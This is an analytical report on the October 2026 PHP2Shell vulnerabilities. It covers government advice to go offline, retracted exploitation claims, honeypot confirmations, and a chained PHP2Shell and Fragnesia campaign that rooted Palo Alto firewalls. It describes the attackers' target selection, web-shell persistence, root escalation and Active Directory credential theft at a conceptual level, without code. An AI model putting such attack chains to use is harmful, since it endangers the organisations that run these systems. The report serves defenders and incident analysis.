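Officials gave their strongest warnings before anyone could know how hard the flaws were to exploit. On the morning of 21 October, before the patches were released, EU cybersecurity officials advised organisations that could not apply them to take the affected websites offline, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*. Rijo reported that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, also urged organisations to take unpatched systems offline. The NSA (2026) emphasised in its advisory how widely PHP is used.

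Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, summarised the agencies' message as patch now or go offline, and wrote that someone had published a working exploit that week. Calif's leaked video had shown a working attack, but the PHP Foundation found no working exploit among the posted ones it checked. Officials and companies had reports like Kelly's when they had to make decisions on Wednesday.

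Some Asian governments ordered inspections without calling for shutdowns. China's industry ministry told organisations to check their systems, upgrade PHP and change passwords and keys where necessary. Changing keys made sense because the flaw could expose a server's memory, and a stolen key would still work after the update. South Korea raised its alert level for private companies. Tencent Cloud, one of China's largest hosting providers, asked customers to update but did not recommend that they go offline.

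The most visible shutdowns were in Japan. On 22 October the bank Mitsubishi UFJ, the brokerage Nomura, the airline ANA and the railway company JR East said they were temporarily suspending some internet services. The insurer Tokio Marine took down its group website, and the brewer Asahi suspended some of its sites and systems. Japan's tax agency took its service offline, while the finance ministry and the weather agency suspended part of theirs. AsiaOne connects this caution to the number of cyber incidents recorded in Japan, which by the end of September had already passed the total for 2025.

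The French telecoms group Orange suspended some PHP-based sites at several subsidiaries. Finland shut down its government's public web services on 21 October. Valtori installed patches overnight and began to restore the services the next day, but its director general, Hannu Naumanen, warned that full restoration could take days or weeks because staff had to test the updated systems carefully. Valtori said that neither a breach nor exploitation of the flaws had caused the outages. The Finnish outage and the Japanese suspensions were precautions and shouldn't be counted as successful attacks.

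### Whether the alarm was proportionate

On 21 October officials knew how severe the flaws were and that strangers were already probing for them. They didn't know how soon criminals would have a reliable exploit, but the BSI, which had taken part in the planning, expected it to be quick. Telling everyone to patch at once was justified. Calderone still supported that advice on 26 October, but said PHP2Shell had not become the "internet is burning" moment people had feared.

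The advice to go offline is harder to judge. It applied to systems that their owners couldn't patch yet, and a tax agency or a bank had good reason to follow it, because a day's outage is temporary but no one can take back stolen customer data. Staying online during the update was a reasonable alternative for a site with little to steal, or one behind a filter that already had PHP2Shell rules. However, the PHP team had warned that filters gave incomplete protection, and on the first day nobody knew how well they would work. Finland's blanket shutdown is the most debatable case because it cut off public services across the whole government, although Valtori began lifting the blocks within about a day.

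Much of the language, including the claim that 70% of the internet was affected, was less careful than the advice. Jones (2026) wrote in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* on 27 October that the security community had come under scrutiny because the threats it warned of had been slow to appear. Site owners who conclude that the experts exaggerated may respond more slowly to the next emergency.

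The damage probably stayed small partly because so many people had acted on the warnings. Felix Kuhlenkamp, head of security at the German digital industry association Bitkom, said on 22 October that many large operators had already updated. But he also described smaller organisations that run a PHP website without paying much attention to it, and some versions of PHP had no official fix at all, so attackers still had many unpatched targets. Even so, when asked on 26 October whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening, Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at watchTowr, answered with a firm no. The owners of neglected websites had mostly not acted on the warnings, so in those first days the difficulty of the attack probably protected their sites more than the warnings did.

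## The first reported break-ins: one withdrawn, others on decoy servers

On 23 October, two days after the PHP release, Palo Alto Networks reported a break-in at a European government body and blamed PHP2Shell. Two days later it withdrew the link to PHP2Shell. The first successful attacks with solid public evidence were on honeypots, vulnerable servers that researchers had set up for attackers to find.

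### The European government body

The report came from Unit 42, the company's research arm, which also investigates intrusions for customers. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2026) appeared at 19:00 UTC on the 23rd, and The Hacker News repeated its main findings. Within two hours of the first exploitation, the attackers had reached the agency's password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords that an intruder can try to crack. They had also reached the secrets behind its multi-factor authentication, the second login step, which is often a code from a phone. Someone who holds those secrets can often generate the codes. The attackers then opened a route into Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts across an organisation's network, and tried to become its administrators.

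Unit 42 also saw signs that an AI agent was doing some of this work. One sign was that the commands came in batches, laid out so that a program could easily read the results. This suggests an AI agent but doesn't prove it, because people who write ordinary attack scripts often label the output the same way.

On 25 October Unit 42 retracted its statement that the attackers had used PHP2Shell. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that researchers had seen an attack "executed in the context of a vulnerable PHP application" and had thought it exploited the new flaws. The company could not confirm that the attackers had used either flaw to get in.

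Unit 42 retracted only its claim about how the attackers got in, not its findings about the intrusion itself, the stolen secrets or the signs of an AI agent. It didn't rule out PHP2Shell, but the attackers could instead have used a flaw in the agency's own software, a stolen password or a web shell from an earlier break-in. The spokesperson's phrase "vulnerable PHP application" is ambiguous, because the flaw could be in the application's own code or in the PHP engine that runs it.

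The original conclusion was an easy mistake to make that week. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet. On 22 October, Censys found more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed release. Almost any PHP website that an intruder entered that day, by whatever means, would therefore have appeared to have the PHP2Shell flaws, so finding them on a compromised machine was very weak evidence that the intruder had used them. To show that, an investigator needs evidence linking a particular request to the commands that followed.

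Unit 42 corrected itself quickly, and against its own commercial interest, since a dramatic case helps to sell security services. The press was slower and less thorough. The Hacker News had run the story on the day of the retraction. It put the correction and the spokesperson's statement above the original text, and the current headline mentions only attempts, but the article's web address and search engine summary still carried the old claim. SC Media UK reported the retraction on 26 October. The same day, *PHP2Shell Hits Government Network with AI Post-Exploit Tools* (Delgado, 2026) presented the case as a confirmed compromise. The compromise was real, but the headline blamed it on PHP2Shell, a claim that Unit 42 had already retracted.

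The security firm Sophos had made a similar correction earlier. According to Greig, it reported a successful exploitation, then withdrew the report on the evening of 22 October, writing that it had seen only a "small number of failed exploitation attempts". John Hultquist, who tracks hackers at Google, was more cautious, saying that his team had not validated any exploitation but that it might already have begun on a limited scale. Two security companies with good access to customers' systems had reported successful exploitation too early, which is a reason to ask for detailed evidence in the cases that followed.

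### Karimi's three decoys

Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, provided such evidence. His decoys ran real PHP, using the last version of its branch before the fix, whereas OffSeq's could only log attempts. He recorded the incoming traffic and the programs that started on the decoys.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, gives the fullest account. On Saturday 24 October, the web server software on three of the decoys started 35 shell commands. A shell here is the ordinary program through which a computer accepts typed commands, which is different from the web shell that an intruder leaves behind. Some accounts shortened the figure to 35 working shells and did not mention that there were only three targets.

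The commands came from two internet addresses, but Karimi warned against assuming there were two attackers, since one person can use both. After gaining access, the attacker or attackers tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, but Karimi's report does not show any malware reaching the decoys. His evidence fits the first of the two PHP flaws, CVE-2026-109618, and does not show anyone using the second.

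Jones reports that Karimi wrote he had seen more than "just a crash followed by a suspicious process". That sequence alone would not show that the attack had worked. A failed memory attack often crashes the program it targets, and because a honeypot attracts many intruders at once, a different attacker may have started the process by another route. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who examined the findings for SC Media UK, said that Karimi had tied each captured request to the shell it started. Unit 42 could not make that connection in the European case.

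Karimi also reported that the attackers had obtained usable contents of the server's memory. This is harmless on a decoy, but a real web server's memory could have included passwords and keys. Marcus Hutchins, a threat researcher at the security firm Expel, confirmed the findings and called them "by far the highest quality confirmation" of real-world exploitation he had seen. Jones described the break-ins as apparently the first successful exploitation of the flaws. They were the first to become public in this much detail, although the security company Dream has since dated some of the firewall break-ins to 23 and 24 October.

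The sender is unknown. The commands did little damage, so the sender may have been a researcher trying out an exploit, but a criminal testing a new tool before using it seriously is at least as likely. Running commands on a stranger's server without permission is illegal in many countries, and most professional researchers would use their own machines.

### GreyNoise's results

GreyNoise also runs some sensors with vulnerable software and counts exploitation as confirmed only if the web server on one of them ran operating-system commands. This is close to Karimi's standard and much stricter than the one behind most early headlines.

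GreyNoise recorded the first successful attack on its decoys at 05:14 UTC on 28 October, a week after the patch and four days after Karimi's. The second came 88 minutes later from the same address, and each took less than twenty seconds. In both cases the commands only made the decoy contact the attacker's own machine and then wait a few seconds, as someone would do to check that an exploit works. GreyNoise's labels link both attacks to the first flaw, as in Karimi's case.

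By 29 October the company had raised its count to at least six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The increase from two to six within about a day could mean that the exploit was spreading, or that the same person had continued testing, since the first two successes came from a single address.

Two successes among the 209,276 attempts that GreyNoise had counted by then is about one in 100,000. That ratio is a poor estimate of the danger to a given website, because many of the attempts used code that could not work against anyone, and only some of GreyNoise's sensors were vulnerable. An attacker with a good exploit might succeed far more often, while most of the others would never succeed.

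### What a decoy can and cannot show

The two sets of results show that someone was sending working attack code over the open internet by 24 October. Until then, the known working exploits had belonged to researchers. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the Australian security company Dvuln, was about right when he said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) that the attacks were real and that code execution had been confirmed "under favourable conditions".

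Karimi stressed that he had configured the decoys to make the attack easier, and warned that the results did not measure how reliably it would work on other servers. This was a sensible choice for a honeypot. He wanted to learn whether anyone had a working exploit and what they would do with it, and a machine that was hard to take over would have recorded mostly failures.

An ordinary server may be harder to break into than these decoys. It may sit behind a web application firewall, run a different PHP version, or have a memory layout that requires the attacker to adapt the exploit. Its owner may also have installed the update. But the owner is usually not watching which programs start on the server, which makes it an easier victim, and it holds data worth stealing.

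Karimi's results make it more likely that some real websites were broken into. The attackers who reached his three decoys were presumably scanning widely, and they had no reason to use their best exploit only on those machines. Among millions of unpatched servers, some must have had settings as favourable to attackers as his. A few unnoticed break-ins there would be unsurprising, and his decoys would not have recorded them. This is an inference from how scanning works, and no published case from those days confirms it.

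O'Reilly pointed out that known victims were also lacking because companies usually confirm a compromise weeks or months later, once their investigators have finished. The shortage of named victims at the end of October is therefore about as consistent with a small number of break-ins as with none.

### The attack that Trail of Bits kept private

Trail of Bits, an American security research firm, said it had gone much further than the exploits then circulating. The insurer Beazley reported on 25 October that the firm had a working exploit it had not released. Dan Guido, chief executive of Trail of Bits, then called the exploit "production-grade". Calderone, relaying the claim to SC Media UK, said the exploit worked reliably against servers with normal settings and real traffic, and that the full attack gave root access.

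If this is accurate, the attack was reliable enough for mass exploitation, unlike the public code. Outsiders can't check the claim while the exploit remains private, and a firm that sells security research benefits from being known for such exploits. The claim is still plausible, because Calif and Wiz had built exploits against several widely used applications, and Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck said his own team had overcome one of the main obstacles to attacking normally configured servers. McIntyre called that work "far from trivial" and knew of no other public or commercial exploit that had done it.

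If Trail of Bits built a reliable exploit within days of the patch, there were probably few break-ins mainly because the work takes time and skill, not because it is impossible. Other people have that skill, and AI reduces the time, so owners of unpatched sites have less reason to hope that nobody else will manage it. Calderone said that an exploit of this kind used against ordinary WordPress sites would make the situation "a much bigger mess".

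Trail of Bits gave site owners more time to update by keeping its exploit private, but it could not prevent others from developing their own. The security analyst Sanabria wrote at the start of the second week that defenders had been lucky so far and that it seemed only a matter of time before someone matched Calif and Trail of Bits. Sanabria also cited research by the firm Root Evidence suggesting that public exploit code is a poor guide to what criminals have. The many broken exploits on public sites were therefore only limited reassurance, because a criminal with a working one would probably not post it there.

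Attackers who can build an exploit may not find it worthwhile, though. Criminals who want to take over websites have easier methods, including stolen passwords and old flaws in plug-ins that owners never updated. For many of them, a PHP exploit would make sense only once someone else had built it and it worked on many sites without adjustment. A state agency interested in one particular organisation might find it worth building for that target alone.

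### The disagreement of 26 October

By Monday 26 October, security companies had seen five days of attacks and drew different conclusions from them. Jake Knott of watchTowr, whose firm had reported no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation, thought the more common question, whether exploitation was happening at all, was the wrong one. Sophos agreed that PHP2Shell had not yet become the mass exploitation event many in the industry had prepared for. Its assessment carries some weight because the company had already announced a successful break-in too early and so had reason to be careful.

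Others saw the same traffic as a warning. Calderone cited the growing number of malware payloads in the Delft lab's data. Andrew Obadiaru of Cobalt, another security company, had said on the 23rd that defenders should treat the quiet as "borrowed time". He expected them to have days, not weeks, once a working technique reached the operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines used for attacks.

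The increase in malware is weaker evidence than it appears, because it can mean that more botnets have copied a useless exploit. Greig reported that botnets were behind some of the attempts. Arctic Wolf, a security firm, linked those it saw to a botnet called Potassium, and Cobalt found attempts tied to one of the many botnets descended from Mirai, malware that has hijacked routers and cameras since 2016. Botnet operators often add new exploit code to their tools as soon as it appears and attach their usual malware to every request, since they lose almost nothing if the exploit fails.

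Obadiaru's argument depends less on the payloads. Hutchins had explained on the 23rd that someone had built a scanner that could recognise vulnerable systems from outside. Several groups probably already had lists of unpatched machines, so they could attack soon after obtaining a reliable exploit. A week without mass exploitation was therefore poor evidence about the following week. Hutchins also said that nobody could predict how long attackers would need. The two sides' expectations differed on this point, but they largely agreed on what had happened so far, and Knott had limited his own answer to "for now".

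Both sides were also watching indiscriminate attacks, the kind that decoys and filters detect best. Hutchins had noted that some companies used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks, probably by states, while others meant crude attempts against everyone, mostly with code that did not work. The evidence he had seen himself on the 23rd was of the second kind. Dream later reported that attackers began breaking into selected firewalls that same day, using an exploit made for that purpose. Knott's answer was correct about indiscriminate attacks, but it did not help the owners of those firewalls.

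On 30 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had taken over firewalls but no WordPress site. The argument about the warnings continued into December. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and the other AI-discovered flaws of what some call "Black October".

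### CISA's listing and its deadline

CISA added both PHP flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on the same Monday. Several news reports, including Information Age's, treated this as official confirmation of successful attacks. The headline of Constantin's article says that CISA "confirms" exploitation of both flaws, but Constantin adds that the entries name no victims and do not describe the evidence behind the decision.

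CISA included the second flaw, which suggests that it was not relying on the decoy results alone. Karimi's evidence showed only the first flaw in use, and GreyNoise had not yet recorded any successful attack. CISA may have had private reports of attacks on the second flaw, or it may have applied its rule that failed attempts count.

In either case, CISA gave federal civilian agencies until Thursday 29 October to fix both flaws, three days after the listing and eight days after PHP released the patches. If CISA waited for proof of a victim before listing a flaw, its deadlines would often come too late, particularly when the flaw can leave so little trace.

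## The campaign against Palo Alto Networks firewalls

The break-ins with the most serious known consequences were on firewalls. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers*, published by the Israeli security company Dream on 26 October 2026, describes an attacker who gained root access to 25 servers in four countries and then got inside a network connected with the US government. Dream did not name the firewalls' manufacturer, but within four days the manufacturer had confirmed attacks on its customers and the press had named it as Palo Alto Networks.

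Dream's researchers had found the attacker's files on 25 October, including a PHP2Shell exploit, lists of targets, logs of the attacks and about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. Karimi and GreyNoise had observed attacks on their decoys, whereas Dream could see what an attacker had prepared and which targets they chose. Attackers keep logs for their own use and have little reason to falsify them. But outsiders had to rely on Dream's reading of the files, which cover only one operation.

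### Why a firewall runs PHP

A network firewall sits between an organisation's internal network and the internet. It examines traffic in both directions and blocks whatever the organisation's rules don't allow. Many network firewalls also handle the encrypted connections that employees use to reach the network from home. Network firewalls are separate products from the web application firewalls that protect websites.

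Administrators set a network firewall's rules through its management interface, a web page opened in a browser. A web server inside the firewall produces that page, and on Palo Alto Networks firewalls it uses PHP. These firewalls therefore have the same weakness as an online shop or blog that uses PHP. The Hacker News makes this point in the title of *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026).

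The PHP flaws affect the firewall's management interface, but normally not the part that filters traffic. If only computers inside the organisation can open the interface, a stranger on the internet can't attack it. Some administrators make it accessible from the internet, perhaps because they work remotely or an outside contractor maintains the device. The login page doesn't stop an attack in that case, because PHP2Shell works without a password.

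A firewall is also more useful to an intruder than most web servers. It sits on the route into the internal network, stores keys for encrypted connections and often has an account on the organisation's user directory to apply different rules to different employees. Owners usually can't install ordinary security software on it, which makes an intruder harder to notice.

### Why the attacker added Fragnesia

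PHP runs with limited permissions on these firewalls, and the operating system further restricts what the web server can change. PHP2Shell let the attacker run commands within those limits. Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice-president of cyber research, told Greig that this was not enough for full control, so the attacker combined it with a second flaw.

That flaw was Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), which lets an attacker with limited access to a machine gain root access. It is in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, on which PAN-OS is based. Its severity score is 7.8, compared with 9.2 for the PHP flaws. FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), a post on a Japanese company's technical blog, explains that Red Hat rates it below critical because an attacker must already have an account on the machine. PHP2Shell gave attackers the equivalent of that account. Someone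 who ranked the flaws separately by score might have put off fixing Fragnesia, even though, combined with PHP2Shell, it could give an attacker without an account full control of a firewall.

Fragnesia had been public for more than five months. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) credits William Bowling of the security team V12 with discovering it, and FORSMILE dates the finder's announcement to 13 May. Linux's developers had fixed it, but firewall owners can't install a Linux update themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer to include the fix in the device's software. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (2026) reported the PAN-OS updates for Fragnesia on 25 November, a month after the attacks. The attacker therefore had to develop an exploit for the new PHP flaws but could use public knowledge to exploit Fragnesia.

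Marcus Hutchins of Expel, who had earlier confirmed Karimi's results, told Greig that he had expected attackers to combine PHP2Shell with a kernel flaw. On a firewall, root access may allow an intruder to change the rules, read stored secrets and hide the evidence.

CISA added Fragnesia to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 28 October, two days after Dream's report, and gave federal agencies until 31 October to fix it. According to *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (Lakshmanan, 2026), the agency wrote that attackers could combine the flaw with the two PHP flaws to plant web shells and run commands as root. This closely matches Dream's account, but FORSMILE points out that the entry includes no number of attacks, date or attacker, and no statement that anyone had used the combination in a real attack.

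Lakshmanan presents the listing as a response to the firewall attacks. If CISA relied on Dream's findings, the entry shows that it took them seriously but adds no independent evidence. CISA may also have had its own reports. Dream lists both PHP flaws as part of the exploit. This could explain why CISA included the second flaw in its catalogue on 26 October, when the published decoy results showed only the first in use.

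### How the attacker chose the targets

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 19,000 firewalls worldwide with an exposed management interface. The attacker then ran a scanning program to check which were online and what software version they ran. From those that answered, the attacker selected as targets firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea whose versions suited the exploit.

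An automated program worked through the resulting list of 240 targets. When an attack succeeded, the program left a web shell, checked that it had root access and logged the result. Fleischer told Greig that the researchers found 24 compromised firewalls and most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October.

| Stage | Number of firewalls | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Management interface exposed to the internet | About 19,000 | Starting point |
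| Answered the scan and revealed their version | About 5,000 | About 26% |
| In the four countries and running a suitable version | 240 | About 5% |
| Taken over | 24 | 10% |

The steepest reduction, from 5,000 firewalls to 240, reflects the attacker's interests and preparation, not the safety of the other 4,760. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 22 October that every PAN-OS version was affected and none yet had a fix. A firewall in Germany or Brazil escaped this campaign because of its location, and an attacker interested in those countries could have chosen different targets.

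A success rate of one in ten is very high compared with the attacks on ordinary PHP servers, where GreyNoise had confirmed at least six successes by 29 October and recorded more than 200,000 attempts on its sensors. The rate is probably higher mainly because a manufacturer ships the same software to all its customers. Two firewalls with the same PAN-OS version are therefore much more alike than two websites, and an exploit adapted to one needs little further work to be used on the other. Dream found that the exploit was private, made for these firewalls and not copied from any public version.

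Fleischer described the attack on the list as "mass exploitation". The attacker automated it and did not choose among the targets on the list, but had prepared the exploit for particular versions of one product. The attack is therefore weak evidence of whether a single program could take over thousands of dissimilar websites. It is more worrying for other mass-produced devices that contain PHP. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Greig that attackers could use the same method against many other kinds of device, and urged owners to replace those that their makers no longer support.

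The attack evidently failed on most of the 240 firewalls. Attacks on memory errors often fail or crash the target, even with a good exploit. Some owners may also have closed the management interface between the scan and the attack, since official warnings had been out for two days by the 23rd. Firewalls with a closed interface were protected, but another attempt could have compromised those that were still exposed.

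The figure of 24 is also a minimum for Palo Alto Networks firewalls as a whole, because it comes from one attacker's files up to about 25 October and would not include break-ins by anyone else.

### What the attacker was doing before the patch

Dream's timeline of the operation starts with "setup" on 8 October, nine days before Amazon's decoys recorded the first known attempt and 13 days before PHP released its fixes. Register numbers for the two flaws had not yet been assigned.

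The date alone is weak evidence that the attacker knew about the flaws during the embargo, whether through a leak or their own research. Setting up an operation can involve only renting a server and installing general-purpose tools. A group that regularly attacks firewalls would have such a server anyway and could have started using it to exploit PHP2Shell when the news came out on 20 October.

The attacker could have built the exploit in the two or three days after the leak. That is fast, but Matt Suiche's team at Tolmo built its own working exploit in less than a day, and a group that already knew PAN-OS well would have had a head start. A draft of the exploit dated before 20 October would be much better evidence that the attacker knew about the flaws early.

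### Why reports count 24 or 25

Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls, as Fleischer did, while the title of Dream's report gives 25 servers. Dream's report mentions three servers at the government-affiliated victim, but Fleischer spoke of two, as did Arghire (2026) in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*.

*Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attacker gained root access to 25 "firewall and management servers", which probably explains the different totals. Palo Alto Networks sells a separate product, Panorama, that lets an administrator control many firewalls from one place. If the attacker took over 24 firewalls and one management server, both totals are right. If that server belonged to the government-affiliated organisation, the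 counts of two firewalls and three servers are also consistent.

This is inferred from the wording of the reports, and someone may have miscounted. Either way, the size of the campaign is about the same, since both totals are about a tenth of the target list.

### The network linked to the US government

On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker planted web shells and did nothing more. Those firewalls were still at risk because the attacker could return through the web shells. The attacker may have been saving the access for future use or planning to sell it.

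The other two firewalls appeared to belong to one organisation, and the attacker went further there. Dream describes it both as a "US government-affiliated environment" and as "a US government organization", but an affiliated organisation could be a contractor or a research institute. Greig notes that Dream did not specify the connection. The headline on Corvin's article, which refers to a "US government network", is therefore more definite than the evidence allows.

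Dream writes that the attacker had a "clear-cut focus" on government targets. Fleischer gave Greig a slightly different account, saying that the attacker discovered the two government-related machines among the firewalls they had already breached and then concentrated on them. Fleischer's account is more convincing because the attacker had built the target list from countries and software versions, neither of which singles out government bodies. The interest in government seems to have guided the second stage of the operation, after the attacker had found a suitable victim in the first.

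The attacker repeatedly targeted one of the two firewalls. The other crashed and never came back online, perhaps because the crash damaged it or because its owner noticed the problem and disconnected it. An exploit that can crash a firewall is risky to use for espionage, because the failure can interrupt an organisation's internet connection and prompt someone to investigate.

The attacker then turned to the organisation's Active Directory. According to Dream's report, the recovered files confirm that the attacker extracted login credentials and listed the directory's contents. The attacker also obtained private keys and a map of the network with its internal addresses. Dream describes the full list of users and groups as an organisational blueprint. An intruder can use it to see which accounts belong to administrators and whom to imitate in a fraudulent email.

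The files are strong evidence that the attacker took over the firewalls. According to Fleischer, the logs show that the attacker ran a command through the installed web shell and confirmed root access. This establishes successful exploitation, which Unit 42 could not establish in the European government case. The stolen directory data are also direct evidence of theft.

Dream's evidence for what happened next is weaker. It could not determine the full extent of the compromise and thought the attacker "likely" still had access to the internal network. It also wrote that "if any of these attacks worked", the damage extended far beyond the firewalls, into the systems that control user accounts. But elsewhere in the same report it states without qualification that the operation ended with persistent access to the organisation's Active Directory domain. The cautious wording is more reliable, because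 an attack script shows only what an intruder was equipped to do, and confirming that it worked requires a record from the target.

An organisation that has lost credentials and private keys needs to replace them, whether or not the intruder has used them yet. Whether they have been used matters more for assessing the consequences of PHP2Shell, because the theft is confirmed but a takeover of the whole network is only a possibility.

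The similarities between this case and the intrusion that Unit 42 had reported on 23 October are too common to connect the two. Attackers in that intrusion also targeted a government body's Active Directory and appeared to use AI, but most intruders who want to spread through a Microsoft network target the directory. The list of 240 also contained only firewalls in the United States and Asia.

CISA declined to comment on Dream's report and referred Greig to its earlier advisories about PHP2Shell. Its refusal to comment is poor evidence for or against the report. CISA helps protect government networks, so it would have good reason to stay silent about a victim during an investigation. It might also decline to discuss a private company's claim if it had not checked it.

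### The attribution to China

Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese actor. Fleischer cited the use of the Chinese language, known Chinese tools and Chinese AI models.

The language is the best of these clues, but it can be misleading. People outside China speak Chinese, and an attacker can plant Chinese text to deceive investigators. AI makes this easier because a model can write comments in any language. If AI wrote much of the code, as Dream suspects, the language of any comments would reveal less about the attacker.

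The tools are weaker evidence, because FOFA is useful to anyone looking for exposed devices and people around the world use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The attacker had also installed Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, which nobody treats as evidence that the attacker is American. Still, the combination makes a Chinese-speaking operator more likely, since someone who doesn't know Chinese would have less reason to choose so many Chinese products.

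The targeted countries, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States, are all of obvious interest to Chinese intelligence, and a criminal who wanted as many victims as possible would be unlikely to choose this set. But North Korea is interested in most of the same countries, and CYFIRMA had linked a separate PHP2Shell scanning campaign to North Korean hackers.

Even if the operator was Chinese, they did not necessarily work for the Chinese state. In early 2026, Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, discovered a Chinese-speaking group that attacked web servers and used AI tools extensively. Talos classes it as a cybercrime group, but its language and software would not have distinguished it from an intelligence agency. In Dream's case, the attention to a government-linked directory suggests espionage more than ordinary crime, but criminals also steal from government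 bodies and sell access to them.

Hutchins said that Dream's report appeared to describe a Chinese threat actor known for attacking edge devices (firewalls, routers and other equipment at the boundary of a network). His opinion carries weight because he had been tracking attempts to exploit PHP2Shell and had criticised loose claims about them. However, he was commenting on how well Dream's account fitted a known pattern, and presented no separate evidence from the victims or the attacker's machines.

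Palo Alto Networks also suspected a state-linked actor, and Jones cites both Dream and Unit 42 for the suspected link to China. The company had access to information from its own customers, so its agreement adds more than another outside opinion would. But Dream had told the company about its findings, so the two assessments may rest partly on the same files.

A Chinese-speaking operator is therefore the most probable explanation, and it is plausible that the operator worked for the Chinese state. The public evidence does not identify an agency or group. Dream wrote of "what appeared to be" a Chinese campaign, a qualification that headlines about "Chinese hackers" leave out.

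### How much the attacker used AI

Dream found several signs of AI use in the attacker's infrastructure. Besides Claude Code, it contained an AI-powered platform for scanning and attacking systems, which the attacker had configured to work with DeepSeek and Kimi. The roughly 40 scripts also had a consistent structure and commenting style, which Dream thought suggested help from AI.

The configured attack platform is the strongest clue because someone had connected it to particular models, but its presence doesn't show what it did in this campaign. Claude Code is an ordinary programming tool that many professional programmers have installed. The style of the scripts is suggestive, but a careful programmer can also write 40 scripts in the same style, especially by copying from one to the next.

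Dream acknowledges that it has "no direct evidence" that AI wrote the exploit or the scripts, and says the operation did not appear to be fully autonomous. Some press accounts were less careful. Jones's article calls the case an "AI-enabled campaign", and The Hacker News summarised it as an "AI-assisted PHP2Shell exploit chain", which applies the AI label to the exploit itself despite the lack of direct evidence.

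The Talos investigation produced stronger evidence of AI use. Talos observed AI-generated instructions for carrying out intrusions, scripts that automated exploits and logic for troubleshooting failed attacks. These materials supported real attacks and connect AI to specific tasks, whereas most of Dream's evidence shows only that the tools were available. Records of the attacker's exchanges with a model, matched to the finished code, would make a similar connection in the firewall case.

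Dream has a commercial interest in the question because it sells AI security products, and a story in which AI catches an attacker who also uses AI is good advertising. It credits one of its products, an autonomous research tool called Hero, with helping to uncover the campaign. Dream's admission that it lacks direct evidence counts in its favour, since a company concerned only with publicity could have left that out.

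The attacker probably used AI for at least some of the programming, given the tools on the server and how common such help has become. AI may also explain why a tailored exploit was ready so soon after the disclosure, since it had greatly shortened the same kind of work for the Wiz researchers. But a skilled team familiar with PAN-OS could have worked quickly without much help, and Dream's findings don't show how much time AI saved.

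### How Palo Alto Networks came to be identified

Dream said it had notified the manufacturer but withheld its name and the affected versions for security reasons, referring only to "a large vendor's firewall software". Readers who had followed the news could already suspect Palo Alto Networks, because Zorz had reported four days earlier that its firewalls were affected while Fortinet and Cisco, two of its main competitors, were still checking their products.

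On 28 October Palo Alto Networks updated its advisory, *CVE-2026-109618 Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), to warn that attackers were exploiting management interfaces exposed to the internet. The warning did not mention Dream. Lakshmanan connected the two reports the next day because they had appeared so close together and other makers of network security products had reported no attacks on theirs. He wrote only that the events "may be related", and this circumstantial evidence supported no stronger claim. Other manufacturers might have reported no attacks because they had not yet found their own victims.

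By 30 October, Jones reported that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks that chained several flaws against a small number of customers' firewalls. He cited both Dream and Unit 42 as the sources on the campaign. By November, The Hacker News was describing the 25 compromised systems as PAN-OS devices without qualification.

This confirmation is valuable because the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate attacks on its own products. It had also just withdrawn a claim about PHP2Shell in the European case, and would have been wary of repeating the mistake. However, the confirmation Jones reports covers less than Dream's full account. "A small number" of firewalls is consistent with 24 but does not verify that total, and the details of the theft from the government-linked organisation still come from Dream.

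For two days, while Dream withheld the name, neither company publicly warned owners of Palo Alto Networks firewalls that attackers were breaking into these devices, so owners with a web shell on theirs had less reason to look for one. But naming the product would have pointed other attackers to it while some PAN-OS versions still had no fix. The two-day delay was defensible under those conditions, provided that Dream and the manufacturer used the time to contact the known victims.

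## How Palo Alto Networks assessed and repaired its products

Palo Alto Networks published its first advisory on PHP2Shell at 16:00 UTC on 21 October, two and a half hours after PHP released its fixes. It did not yet have a fix of its own. It began releasing fixed versions of PAN-OS, the firewalls' operating system, within days, but took until 24 November to repair Fragnesia, the Linux flaw that had given the attacker root access.

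### The first version of the advisory

On 21 October Palo Alto Networks listed every version of PAN-OS and of Panorama, its central management product, as affected, and gave no date for a fix to either. It said several other products were unaffected, including the cloud services Prisma Access and Cloud NGFW. It also said it knew of no malicious exploitation of its products. That was probably true at the time, because most of the firewall break-ins that Dream later found took place on 23 and 24 October.

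According to the advisory, every firewall was affected whatever its configuration, but the risk was highest where the management interface accepted connections from the internet.

### Why the company's score was lower than PHP's

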